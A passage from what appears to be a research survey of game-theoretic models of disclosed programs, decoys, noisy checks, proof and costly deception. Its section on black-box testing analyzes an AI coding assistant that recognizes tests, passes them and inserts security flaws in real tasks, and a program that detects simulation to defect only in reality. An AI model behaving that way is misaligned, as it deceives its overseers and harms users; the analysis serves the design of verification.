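A free agent gets 6 from a bound agent and 1 from another free agent, so its expected payoff is 6λ + (1 − λ) = 1 + 5λ. It can't do better, because defecting earns more than cooperating whatever text it shows, and showing any other text would make bound agents defect too.

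A bound agent gets R = 5 from another bound agent and S = 0 from a free one, for an average of 5λ. Its best alternative is to defect openly. If it shows any other text, bound agents defect against it, and free agents defect anyway, so the most it can get is P = 1. A bound agent therefore prefers the identical-code program, or is at least indifferent, when

λR + (1 − λ)S ≥ P.

Solving for λ gives λ ≥ (P − S)/(R − S), so the threshold here is 1/5. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 that some researchers use, it would be 1/3. The temptation payoff T does not appear because a bound agent that shows the identical-code program can never get it.

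A bound agent can have reason to cooperate even though defection is dominant, because it chooses its program before the meeting and other bound agents respond to that program's text. Cooperating lowers its payoff by 1 and, with probability λ, raises it by 5. If the agent could rewrite its program after seeing that the texts matched, it would defect, but it would then be a free agent.

The table shows what happens if every agent shows the identical-code program.

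| Share bound (λ) | Bound agent's average payoff | Free agent's average payoff | Both cooperate (λ²) | Only one cooperates | Both defect | Would a bound agent rather defect openly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1% | 18% | 81% | Yes |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4% | 32% | 64% | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% | No |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 81% | 18% | 1% | No |

The first row is not an equilibrium. When only a tenth of agents are bound, each bound agent would rather show a program that always defects. If they all do so, nobody cooperates and everyone gets 1. Free agents also lose, since their payoff falls from 1.5 to 1.

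Passing the threshold does not by itself produce much mutual cooperation. When half the agents are bound, a free agent exploits a bound one in half of all meetings, and both agents cooperate in only a quarter. Bound agents accept this because open defection would earn them 1 instead of 2.5.

Passing the threshold does not guarantee any cooperation, because open defection by everyone is an equilibrium at every λ. Suppose that some bound agents run the identical-code program and the rest defect openly. Running the identical-code program then earns more than open defection if more than one in five of the agents who show it also run it. When half the agents are bound (λ = 0.5), this requires over a quarter of the bound agents to run it. When λ is 0.9, about 3% is enough. Open defectors don't affect the comparison, because a bound agent gets 1 from them whichever program it runs.

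If exactly one in five of the agents that show the identical-code program run it, bound agents are indifferent between showing it and defecting openly, and there is a partly pooling equilibrium. A reader who sees an open defector knows that it is bound, because free agents always prefer the decoy. The equilibrium is unstable, since a small change in the number of cooperators would give bound agents a reason to switch, to cooperation if the number rose and to open defection if it fell.

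### When nobody can see who is bound by choice

So far, λ has been fixed. Now suppose each agent can choose whether to be bound, and nobody else can see the choice. A free agent earns 1 more than a bound agent running the identical-code program, whichever type it meets, so every bound agent gains by becoming free.

If agents keep moving to the type that earns more, λ falls. As long as the remaining bound agents cooperate, the payoff gap stays at 1 however rare they become, so λ falls to zero. Bound agents might instead start to defect openly once λ drops below 1/5, in which case some could remain, but nobody would cooperate. Either way, a population that began at λ = 0.9, with average payoffs of 4.5 and 5.5, ends up with everyone getting 1. We would expect this from the theorem on undetectable deviations, because an unseen switch from bound to free is such a deviation.

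If agents could see who was bound, they would instead have an incentive to be bound. Bound agents could cooperate with each other and defect against everyone else, for a payoff of 1 + 4λ, while free agents would get only 1. Even if only a tenth of agents were bound, their payoff would be 1.4. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Talk* (Bachi, Ghosh and Neeman, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion about conversations in which players learn each other's strategies. If they learn them with certainty, the range of equilibrium outcomes is much as in Tennenholtz's folk theorem and includes mutual cooperation.

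### Secret handshakes and mimics

Biologists and economists had already studied how cooperators might recognize each other without verification. In *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, Robson (1990) introduced a mutant into a population stuck in a poor but stable pattern of behavior. The mutant gives a costless signal, which Robson called a secret handshake, and looks for the same signal in others. Against agents who don't give it, the mutant behaves as they do and so loses nothing. When two mutants meet, they play a better pattern, so mutants earn more than the rest of the population and spread.

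How long the improvement lasts depends on whether copying the signal is advantageous. In the stag hunt with payoffs of 9 for hunting stag together and 7 for hunting rabbits together, handshakers can invade a population that hunts rabbits. A mimic that gives the signal but hunts rabbits gets 8 from a handshaker, while handshakers get 9 from each other, so mimics do worse once handshakers are common and the improvement can last.

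In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a mimic gets 6 from a handshaker, while handshakers get only 5 from each other. Robson concluded that a population can reach the better outcome for a time but not permanently. He was more optimistic about the repeated game, where the argument seemed to imply that cooperation would inevitably evolve in the end.

Free agents in the model above are mimics. Suppose a population contains handshakers, mimics and plain defectors who give no signal. Handshakers earn 5 against each other, 0 against mimics and 1 against plain defectors, who always earn 1. Handshakers therefore do better than plain defectors as long as they make up more than a fifth of the agents who give the signal, which is the same threshold as in the model above. Mimics do better still, because they earn 1 more than a handshaker would against anyone who gives the signal, just as a free agent earns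 1 more than a bound one.

In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) followed this process further, using a signal that lowers the sender's payoff. Handshakers invade a population of defectors, mimics invade the handshakers, and a new group then arrives with a different handshake that the mimics don't know. The population can cycle between cooperation and defection indefinitely. Wiseman and Yilankaya calculated in the 1999 draft that cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become very rare, but in the published version they claim only that it occurs a positive fraction of the time.

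They also simulated populations with more frequent mutations and found that cooperation could last for long periods. It generally did better when mutual cooperation paid much more than mutual defection and when exploiting a cooperator brought little extra. In some cases, however, a higher payoff for exploitation increased cooperation.

The cycle qualifies the conclusion that λ falls to zero, which assumes that free agents know which text to copy. A few bound agents could agree on a new version of the identical-code program, perhaps with one extra space, and cooperate only with each other. The program's sensitivity to trivial differences, which Howard saw as a weakness, would then protect them, and they would earn slightly more than 1 while everyone else got 1. This protection would probably be brief, because a free agent could copy the new text exactly after seeing it once, whereas mimicking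 a biological signal requires a mutation.

### When the ability to deceive evolves

In the handshake models, anyone can become a mimic. In *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, Heller and Mohlin (2019) let the ability to deceive evolve alongside preferences, but attach a fitness penalty to it. Each agent's type has two parts: preferences over the outcomes of the game, which need not match its material payoffs, and a level of cognitive sophistication. Preferences correspond roughly to the running program, since they determine what the agent will do. The lowest level of sophistication carries no penalty, and the penalty grows with each higher level. Heller and Mohlin suggest that it might come from the energy a larger brain uses, or from time the agent could have spent learning other skills.

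Agents meet in random pairs. If one agent is more sophisticated, it has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. The victim then plays a best response to this false belief. Without deception, the agents see each other's true preferences and play a Nash equilibrium given them. Types with higher material payoffs, net of the cost of sophistication, become more common. A population is stable if no small group of newcomers can do better than the agents already in it.

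In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation is stable exactly when the gain from defecting against a cooperator, T − R, is no more than what Heller and Mohlin call the effective cost of deception. This is the smallest ratio, across levels of sophistication, of a level's cost to its chance of deceiving an agent at the lowest level. Suppose everyone is at the lowest level and cooperates, but prefers to defect against anyone they expect to defect. A newcomer who deceives them half the time gains T − R in half of its meetings and nothing in the others, which averages 0.5 in the standing example. If the required level costs 0.6, deception doesn't pay and cooperation is stable, but if it costs 0.3, deceivers invade.

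The model of bound and free agents is an extreme case in which deception has no cost and always succeeds. The effective cost of deception is therefore zero, less than the gain of 1, so cooperation can't last in either model if agents can choose to deceive.

With a known text, the bound and free agents end in mutual defection, but in Heller and Mohlin's model the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable state when deception is easy. Mutual defection is unstable because a few newcomers can see each other's preferences, cooperate among themselves and defect against everyone else. This is Robson's handshake, except that equally sophisticated mimics can't fake it, because agents at the same level always see each other's real preferences. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that such populations cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods in which agents of different levels coexist and behave inefficiently.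 Two free agents in a program game can't see each other's running programs, so the newcomers would have to rely on a text that others can copy.

Heller and Mohlin also assume that victims believe a deceiver's story however common deception has become. Their reason is that different deceivers tell different stories, so nobody hears the same one often enough to judge its reliability. This is reasonable for human liars but fits decoys badly, because all the free agents in the earlier model show the same text, and an agent that remembered past meetings could count how often defection followed it. Heller and Mohlin suggest that future research study a model in which sophisticated agents copy the signals of simpler ones and everyone draws correct inferences. The model of bound and free agents is a simple version of this, with one signal and no payoff penalty for copying it.

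In an extension, Heller and Mohlin let agents' preferences depend on whom they meet. A population can then protect itself by becoming more sophisticated. Suppose being at level 2 lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and lets it always deceive level 1, while being at level 3 lowers its payoff by 2 and lets it always deceive level 2. A population at level 1 can't sustain cooperation, because an agent that moved to level 2 would gain 1 by deceiving the others and lose only 0.5. If everyone is at level 2, cooperation is stable, because an agent that moved to level 3 would gain 1 but lose another 1.5. Everyone then gets a net payoff of 4.5, giving up 0.5 to deter deception even though nobody attempts it. Agents can't recover the 0.5 by dropping back to level 1, because the others would recognize them and defect.

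Deceivers and their victims can also coexist in a stable population, though Heller and Mohlin's example is a different game, Hawk-Dove, in which a victim who gives way to an aggressor does better than one who fights back. A stable mixture exists when deception always succeeds, each level of sophistication reduces an agent's payoff slightly more than the last, and an aggressor gains more from exploitation than the victim loses. Agents cooperate with others at their own level and exploit those below, and the payoff lost to sophistication exactly cancels the extra gains. In the model of bound and free agents, nothing cancels the free agents' advantage, so a mixture can last only if agents can't change type.

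The finding that costly deception can make cooperation stable depends on undeceived agents always seeing the other agent's type. When Heller and Mohlin let undeceived agents see it only some of the time, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was never stable, even if the agents almost always saw it and however much deception cost.

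## Models of partial verification: how often a decoy must be caught

Other models of imperfect observation give more hopeful results than Heller and Mohlin's. With payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0, a check that catches one decoy in five is enough to keep two players honest, provided that it never flags honest code and the players fix in advance how their programs respond to it.

### A noisy check

Levine and Pesendorfer (1999), in *The Evolution of Cooperation Through Imitation*, studied players who get a hint, before they act, of whether the other player follows the same strategy. The hint might be a blush or something they have seen of the other player's dealings with third parties. Block and Levine (2012), in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information, and Repeated Games*, built on this idea. In their model, each player chooses a code of conduct, which specifies how to respond to a signal about the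 other player's code. The signal may warn that the two codes differ. A player receives this warning with probability p if the codes are the same and with probability q if they differ. The two players' signals are independent.

For programs, we can think of the warning as an alarm from a check on whether the other player runs the code it shows. Then q is the probability that the check flags a decoy (the detection rate), and p is the probability that it flags an honest disclosure (the false-alarm rate).

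Suppose both players disclose a program that defects if the check raises an alarm and cooperates otherwise. Block and Levine use the payoffs 6, 5, 1 and 0, so each player either keeps 1 or gives 5 to the other. An honest player keeps the 1 only after a false alarm, which has probability p, and receives 5 unless the other player's check gives a false alarm. Its expected payoff is

p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p.

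A player who shows the same program but always defects keeps the 1 for certain, and receives 5 only if the other player's check misses the decoy. Its expected payoff is

1 + 5(1 − q) = 6 − 5q.

Honesty pays at least as well as the decoy if 5 − 4p ≥ 6 − 5q, which gives

q ≥ 1/5 + 4p/5.

A check that catches 30% of decoys and flags 5% of honest programs meets this condition, because an honest program earns 4.8 and a decoy earns 4.5. If the same check flags 20% of honest programs, an honest program earns only 4.2, so players prefer the decoy.

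Suppose the check flags an honest program with probability p and a decoy with probability q. For any Prisoner's Dilemma, an honest player expects (1 − p)²R + p(1 − p)(T + S) + p²P, and a player with a decoy expects (1 − q)T + qP. Without false alarms, a decoy is no better than honesty when q ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). The numerator is the gain from an undetected decoy, and the denominator is what the player loses if the decoy is caught. The check must catch half of all decoys when T, R, P and S are 5, 3, 1 and 0, but only a fifth when they are 6, 5, 1 and 0. If it also flags 10% of honest programs, the required rates rise to about 53% and 28%.

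The designer of a check can often make it stricter, but this causes more false alarms. In the cooperative equilibrium nobody uses a decoy, so every alarm is false, and each player's payoff of 5 − 4p depends only on the false-alarm rate p. The best setting is therefore the one with the fewest false alarms that still meets the condition. Even a check that flags 60% of decoys and 50% of honest programs can support this equilibrium, but it only just meets the condition, and each player gets only 3. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, since players can always ignore the check and defect.

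Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, added a detector of this kind to a signaling game in which the sender always wants the receiver to misidentify its type. If the detector gives alarms at random, the game is ordinary cheap talk. If the detector is perfect, the sender cannot lie successfully. Between these extremes, they proved that detectors with high detection rates encourage more honesty than detectors with low false-alarm rates. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the difference is small. Raising the detection rate by one percentage point lowers the decoy's payoff by 0.05, while lowering the false-alarm rate by one percentage point raises the honest payoff by 0.04. Their numerical results also suggest that deceptive senders sometimes benefit from an accurate detector.

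The condition on q must hold for every decoy a player could use, so it depends on the detection rate for the decoy that is hardest to catch. If some decoy triggers the alarm only as often as honest code does, then q equals p, and no false-alarm rate below 100% satisfies the condition. Levine and Pesendorfer, for example, start from an environment in which players recognize their own strategy perfectly and cooperate, then add a strategy that can masquerade as any other, and cooperation disappears. The masquerading strategy is an undetectable deviation, so Duclaux and colleagues' theorem would lead us to expect this effect.

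### Repeated meetings

A weaker check can be enough when players meet more than once. Suppose they play two rounds, with one check before the first and no false alarms. Block and Levine consider a code that defects in both rounds after an alarm. Otherwise it cooperates in the first round and copies the other player's first move in the second. Two honest players get 10 each.

A player who defects in both rounds expects 7 − 5q, which is always less than the 10 from honesty. The better deviation is to cooperate in the first round and defect in the second. If the check misses it, the player earns 5 + 6 = 11. If the check catches it, the player earns 0 in the first round by cooperating with a defector, then 1 in the second. The expected payoff is 11 − 10q, so honesty is at least as good if q is 1/10 or more. An undetected deviation still gains only 1, but a player who is caught now loses the benefits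 of cooperation in both rounds.

With N rounds, two honest players cooperate until one of them defects, and the best deviation is to defect only in the last round. This earns 5N + 1 if the check misses it and N − 1 if not, compared with 5N for honesty. The condition becomes

q ≥ 1/(4N + 2).

The formula holds for two or more rounds. With a single round, a deviator defects immediately and gets 1 instead of 0 when caught, so the threshold is 1/5 rather than 1/6.

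Block and Levine leave false alarms out of their repeated examples. With the same code, a false alarm before the first round destroys cooperation in every round, so false alarms do more harm in longer games. The table shows the detection rate needed with and without false alarms.

| Rounds | No false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 10% | 15.9% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 11.2% |
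| 100 | 0.25% | 9.9% |

As the game gets longer, the required detection rate falls towards zero if there are no false alarms. If there are, it falls only to 2p − p², the probability that at least one of two honest programs triggers a false alarm. This is because the last-round gain hardly matters in a long game, so a decoy is unprofitable only if it breaks up cooperation more often than an honest program does. If more than 20% of honest programs trigger an alarm, a very long game with this code requires a higher detection rate than a single round does.

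Block and Levine also use the signal to explain why third parties might tell the truth. In their example, people first have a gift to give, then hope to receive one, and finally act as witnesses who can report on others at a small loss to themselves. A witness has nothing left to gain and would normally stay silent. But if the code requires honest reporting, someone who plans to stay silent may be detected before then and not receive a gift. Reporting is then worthwhile if the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by enough to offset the witness's loss. An auditor of other people's code might have a similar reason to be honest if it still needed something from players who could detect its plans.

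### Populations that already contain decoys

The threshold of 1/5 assumes that everyone else is honest. We can relax this by adding a check to the population of bound and free agents, in which a share λ must run the code they show and the rest show a decoy. Suppose there are no false alarms. A bound agent gets 5 from another bound agent. Against a free agent, it gets 1 if the check catches the decoy and 0 if not. A free agent gets 6 − 5q on average from a bound agent and 1 from another free agent. Bound agents do at least as well as free ones if

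q ≥ 1/(1 + 4λ).

When nearly everyone is bound, the required detection rate is close to 20%, as in Block and Levine's model. It rises to 33% when half the agents are bound and 71% when a tenth are. Without a check, free agents always earn more, and bound agents die out however common they are at first. With a check that catches half of all decoys, bound agents earn more once they make up over a quarter of the population. Agents who can change type would move towards honesty when the bound share is above that threshold and away from honesty when it is below.

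Levine and Pesendorfer ask which strategy a population would settle on in the long run. In their model, players usually copy whichever existing strategy earns the most, sometimes copy another player at random, and very rarely try something new. A strategy wins in the long run if it earns more than each rival whenever at least half of the players use it and the others all use the rival. With the payoffs 6, 5, 1 and 0, this requires

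q > 1/3 + 2p/3,

which matches the threshold of 33% above when half the agents are bound and there are no false alarms. A check that catches a quarter of decoys can therefore protect cooperation that already exists, but in this model the population would still end up defecting in the long run.

A mediocre signal can leave everyone worse off than no signal at all. In another of Levine and Pesendorfer's examples, players can trade, refuse to trade, or harm the other player at some loss to themselves. With a good enough signal, they trade with players who seem to use their own strategy and harm those who seem to use a different one. With a poor signal, they refuse to trade but do no harm. With a signal in between, which is too weak to support trade but strong enough to support hostility, they refuse to trade with players who seem to use their own strategy and still harm those who seem to use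 a different one.

### Choosing a response after the signal arrives

A result from the theory of commitment seems to contradict Block and Levine. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that the first mover loses the advantage of commitment if the other player observes the move with even slight noise. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, sets out Bagwell's numerical example, which we can read as a choice of output by the two firms discussed earlier, one of which commits to a high output. The leader's payoffs come first.

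| | Follower produces less | Follower produces the normal amount |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader produces more** | 5, 2 | 3, 1 |
| **Leader produces the normal amount** | 6, 3 | 4, 4 |

If the follower sees the leader's choice perfectly, the leader produces more, the follower responds by producing less, and the leader gets 5 instead of 4. Suppose instead that the follower receives a report of the leader's choice that is wrong 1% of the time. A follower who is sure that the leader has produced more will treat any report to the contrary as a mistake and produce less anyway. Since the leader's choice then has no effect on the follower, the leader would rather produce the normal amount and get 6. The only remaining equilibrium in pure strategies is for both firms to produce the normal amount, as if the follower had seen nothing.

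Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on excluding mixed strategies. When the noise is small, there is always a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. In the example, the leader produces more 99% of the time. A report that it has produced the normal amount is then equally likely to be true or mistaken, so the follower is indifferent. The follower responds to that report by producing less about 49% of the time, which makes the leader indifferent too. The leader's average payoff is 4.99, almost the full value of commitment. Turocy calculates that such an equilibrium exists as long as the reports are right at least three-quarters of the time.

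Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the defense to games with several leaders and followers. They showed that, for almost all payoffs, the game with a little noise has an equilibrium whose outcome is close to one that is possible under perfect observation. It is less clear that players would find such an equilibrium. Van Damme and Hurkens offer a theory of equilibrium selection that favors it, and players in the laboratory test by Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, ended up close to it. But Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, studied many kinds of learning and evolutionary processes and found that almost all of them could lead to the outcome without commitment, and that many led only to that outcome.

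Players in Block and Levine's model can cooperate using a very noisy signal, without mixing, because they choose how to respond to the signal before it arrives. Bagwell's follower chooses afterwards and has no reason to act on a report it believes is false. Players in Block and Levine's cooperative equilibrium also know that every alarm is false, but their codes require them to defect anyway. A player who planned to respond differently would be using a different code, which the other player's check might detect.

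In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this timing matters even for a perfect check. If players could choose their actions after seeing the result, each would defect regardless of the result, because defection is dominant. The threshold for q therefore applies only if the check examines the program that will act and nobody can replace that program after the check.

### Paying for a check

Checks also take time and money. If disclosers were always honest, a reader would have no reason to check, but if nobody checked, disclosers would have reason to deceive. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard leader-follower games, even a small cost of observing the leader makes equilibrium payoffs the same as if the leader's move were invisible. As with noise, commitment regains its value if players are not perfectly rational.

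In a trust game, checking programs can still support cooperation when each check reduces the reader's payoff, though some decoys go undetected. Suppose a reader can walk away, trust a disclosed program without checking it, or check it and trust it only if it passes. A check reduces the reader's payoff by k, and an undetected decoy reduces it by l. The discloser gets b if the reader trusts an honest program, g if the reader trusts a decoy, and nothing if the reader catches a decoy or walks away. If g is larger than b, the discloser cannot always be honest in an equilibrium with trust, because the reader would stop checking and the discloser would then gain more from a decoy.

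In the equilibrium with trust, the reader must be indifferent between checking and trusting blindly. A check costs k every time and saves l only if there is a decoy to catch. If decoys appear with probability d, the two options are equally good when k = d × l, so

d = k/l.

The discloser must also be indifferent. Honesty earns b, and a decoy earns g only if the reader does not check. If the reader checks with probability c, then b = (1 − c) × g, so

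c = 1 − b/g.

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives an example in which Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the company is honest, they split a $50,000 profit equally. If it is not, the AI pretends to malfunction and takes all $150,000. If Alice has no way to check, she leaves her money in the bank, where it earns no interest. The company then shares part of the AI's source code, and Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the AI and learn what it will do. In the equilibrium with trust, the company deceives her 7% of the time ($7,000/$100,000), and she pays for a simulation five times out of six (1 − $25,000/$150,000). On average, she gains $16,250 and the company gains $25,000.

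The table shows how this equilibrium changes with the price of a simulation.

| Price of a simulation | Company deceives | Alice simulates | Alice's average gain | Company's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1% | 83% | $23,750 | $25,000 |
| $7,000 | 7% | 83% | $16,250 | $25,000 |
| $15,000 | 15% | 83% | $6,250 | $25,000 |
| Over $20,000 | – | Never | 0 | 0 |

Cheaper checks reduce the share of decoys but don't make Alice check more often, because how often she checks depends on the company's payoffs and how often the company deceives depends on hers. If the company had more to gain from deceiving her, she would check more often, but the share of decoys would stay the same. If a check costs more than $20,000, her expected profit no longer covers the risk and the checks, so she walks away. Even when checks are cheap, there is a second equilibrium in which the company usually deceives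 and Alice, expecting this, walks away without checking.

These figures assume that the check never misses. If it catches a decoy only with probability q, Alice has to check more often to get the same effect, at a rate of c = (1 − b/g)/q. If q is below 1 − b/g, which is 83% in the example, the company would gain from deceiving her even if she checked every time. The required rate is so much higher than in the Prisoner's Dilemma because getting away with a decoy multiplies the company's gain by six, while it raises a player's payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma only from 5 to 6. Fines or deposits would lower the required rate by making a failed deception costly.

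The simulation must also run the code that will manage the money. Kovařík and colleagues acknowledge that the other side might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it. Alice would then pay $7,000 for an accurate prediction of a program that won't be used.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that if distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, making that player easy to simulate creates an equilibrium that is better for both players. This result does not cover the ordinary simultaneous-move Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player who learned the other's action would defect whatever it was. In other games, simulation can harm both sides. Suppose two partners could each earn 100 from a joint project, after which one of them protects the money with a secret password. If the other can easily simulate the choice of password, they can steal the money, so the first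 partner refuses to start the project.

In a long relationship, past checks can partly replace new ones. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a receiver who decides each period whether to pay for an inspection of a sender who might be committed to honesty. Each inspection that finds no deception improves the sender's reputation, and the receiver gradually inspects less. A detected deception ends the relationship, and detections tend to cluster after bursts of inspection. A temporary punishment can deter the sender as effectively as a permanent break, as long as others can see it.

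### Testing a program without seeing its code

Black-box tests constrain a program's behavior in live use only if the program cannot tell live inputs from tests. Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, analyze a company that gives an AI coding assistant 1,000 test tasks. If none of the results contains a deliberate security flaw, the company uses the assistant for 10,000 real tasks. Before testing, the company thinks it equally likely that the assistant is safe or that it would benefit from inserting flaws.

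If an unsafe assistant inserted flaws in a random 1% of tasks, it would almost certainly fail at least one of 1,000 tests. After 1,000 clean results, the odds that the assistant is unsafe would be less than 1 in 20,000. But if an unsafe assistant could recognize every test, it could pass them all and insert flaws afterwards, so the company would learn nothing from the clean results. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected emissions tests and reduced emissions during them. HP printers accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing and began to reject them after an update timed to take effect months later. This behavior can also arise without a designer intending it. In one experiment, researchers checked digital organisms for fast replication only in certain episodes, and the organisms evolved to replicate quickly in all the others.

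Suppose instead that the assistant cannot tell tests from real tasks, so it has to insert flaws at the same rate in both. If it gains only from flaws in real tasks, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000. At that rate, it has a 63% chance of failing at least one test. If it passes them all, it inserts about 10 flaws in 10,000 real tasks. Doubling the number of tests would halve the number of flaws but leave the chance of catching the assistant at about 63%, because the assistant would halve its rate.

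The deterrent effect is much stronger if an unsafe assistant also gains something from real tasks that it does honestly. Kovařík and colleagues' formula implies that with 1,000 tests, the assistant does best by never inserting flaws if an honest task is worth even a thousandth as much to it as a flawed one. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where honest cooperation yields 5 and successful exploitation yields 6, one test would be enough. A program that defects with probability d in the real game must also defect with probability d in the test. Its owner gains at most d from this and loses 4d on average, because failing the test replaces mutual cooperation with mutual defection.

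These results assume that the assistant can never tell a test from a real task. Suppose that 1% of real tasks contain some sign that no test could include. An assistant that inserts flaws only when it sees this sign passes every test and then inserts about 100 flaws in 10,000 tasks. With 1,000 tests, waiting for a sign is the best plan if at least 1 in 1,001 real tasks contains one. Adding tests makes waiting more attractive, because it raises the risk of getting caught for inserting flaws at any other time.

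If signs appear only in tests, and most tests have them, a task without any sign is probably real, so an unsafe assistant may insert a flaw. But some tests also lack signs, so the company can still catch it, and more tests improve the odds. Occasional unrealistic tests are therefore less dangerous for a tester than real situations that no test can imitate. Testing is also limited by what the tester can recognize, since an unsafe assistant would choose flaws that look like honest mistakes or that nobody notices.

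### Voluntary proof

An honest player may be able to prove that its disclosed code is the code that runs, so the reader need not check it. If proof is free and everyone knows that honest players can supply it, a player that offers none looks suspicious. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) traces this idea to 1981 work by Grossman and Milgrom, which showed that under a range of conditions the option of proof leads players to reveal all their private information, a process economists call unraveling.

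Suppose three programs keep their promises 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and each program's owner can prove its record. If nobody offers proof, readers expect the average, 60%. The owner of the best program gains by proving its record, and readers then expect only 45% from the other two, so the owner of the 60% program gains by offering proof too. Only the worst program is left without proof, and readers can infer that it is the 30% one.

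When agents are either bound or free, unraveling takes a single step. If every bound agent can prove that it is bound, any agent without proof must be free, and showing a copy of the bound agents' program no longer helps a free agent.

Unraveling can fail if some honest players cannot prove anything, because a player who offers no proof may still be honest. Suppose that 50 of 100 agents are bound, that 20 of these can prove it, and that agents with proof cooperate only with each other. Of the 80 agents without proof, 30 are bound. This is well above one in five, the share at which bound agents can cooperate with everyone who shows the right text. The bound agents without proof can therefore still cooperate this way, and free agents can still exploit them. If 40 of the bound agents have proof, only 10 of the remaining 60 are bound, which is less than one in five. Those 10 then do better by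 defecting, so giving proof to most honest agents can leave the others worse off.

The cost of proof can also prevent unraveling. When a tenth of agents are bound, being visibly bound raises an agent's payoff only from 1 to 1.4, so a proof that costs more than 0.4 is not worth supplying.

Even free and reliable proof may reveal too much. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's main example, one country proposes to another how to divide disputed territory, without knowing whether the other's army is strong or weak. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes an offer that a strong country will reject, and they go to war. The strong country could avoid this by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point in its defenses, which would make a surprise attack worthwhile. It therefore refuses, and the war happens. A program's owner may face a similar choice if proving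 which program it runs would expose trade secrets or a security flaw.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose conditional disclosure as a solution. Each player submits a device that reveals its private information only to players whose own devices will reveal theirs and carry out the agreed actions. Anyone who submits a different device learns nothing and faces punishment. The strong country could then admit inspectors on the condition that the other side's device rules out a surprise attack. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a folk theorem for such games, under which the players can reach any efficient outcome that gives each at least what it could secure against punishment.

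They also describe programs that approximate these devices by simulating each other, so cooperation does not require identical texts. The programs receive no information about how deep in the chain of simulations they are. A program that could detect that it was in a simulation could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game, just as a coding assistant that detects tests can pass them and insert flaws later.

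Conditional disclosure protects private information, but each player must still show that the shared code governs its behavior, which DiGiovanni and Clifton name as an obstacle. Sharing the code may also reveal the information the device was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies read each other's full code and report only what the devices permit. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. This would keep the code private, but each agent would still need evidence that the copy in the box matches the agent acting outside it.

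## Models of costly deception: penalties, deposits and the price of a decoy

A player who could deceive unnoticed may still stay honest if deceiving would lose them more than they gain. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns games in which payoffs depend only on the actions. If running a decoy itself reduces a player's payoff, swapping a cooperative program for a look-alike that defects can leave that player worse off, even though the other player sees no change.

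### The price of a decoy

The following calculation is new, though published models contain close relatives of it. Suppose that preparing and running a decoy costs c, while running the disclosed program costs nothing extra. Both players show the identical-code program. Against an honest player, another honest player gets R, and a player who secretly runs a defector gets T − c. Honesty is at least as good if

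c ≥ T − R.

With the payoffs 6, 5, 1 and 0, a decoy must cost at least 1. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however much a decoy costs, because a player who expects defection can defect openly and avoid that cost.

Heller and Mohlin's condition for stable cooperation is based on the same comparison, adjusted for failed attempts at deception. In their main model, if everyone in a stable population takes the same action, then all agents are at the lowest level of sophistication and incur no cost for the ability to deceive. The cost of that ability protects cooperation in such a population without reducing anyone's payoff.

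With the payoffs 6, 5, 1 and 0, a decoy earns 1 more than honesty, before its cost, against either an honest player or another deceiver, so the threshold doesn't depend on how many others deceive. With 5, 3, 1 and 0, a decoy gains 2 against an honest player but only 1 against another deceiver. If the decoy costs 1.5, deceiving is worthwhile only when most others are honest. The population then settles at half honest and half deceptive, with everyone averaging 1.5, which is still more than the 1 from mutual defection.

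Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, studied a population of conditional cooperators, open defectors, and deceivers who pay a fee in each encounter to pass as cooperators. If everyone can meet everyone, deceivers do better than cooperators only when the fee is below T − R. When players were fixed on a grid and met only their four neighbors, deceivers could survive alongside cooperators above that threshold, for example at a fee of 0.31 with T − R at 0.3. In that case, a deceiver surrounded by cooperators earns 3.96, while each of those cooperators, with one deceiver and three cooperators around it, earns 2.7. Players who copy successful neighbors will therefore often copy the deceiver, although cooperators who meet only each other earn 4.

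At low fees, raising the fee could increase the share of deceivers on the grid. Cooperators displaced open defectors, open defectors displaced deceivers because open defectors paid no fee, and deceivers displaced cooperators. A higher fee hurt open defectors most, and they were the deceivers' main rivals. A higher fee reduced deception only after open defectors had died out.

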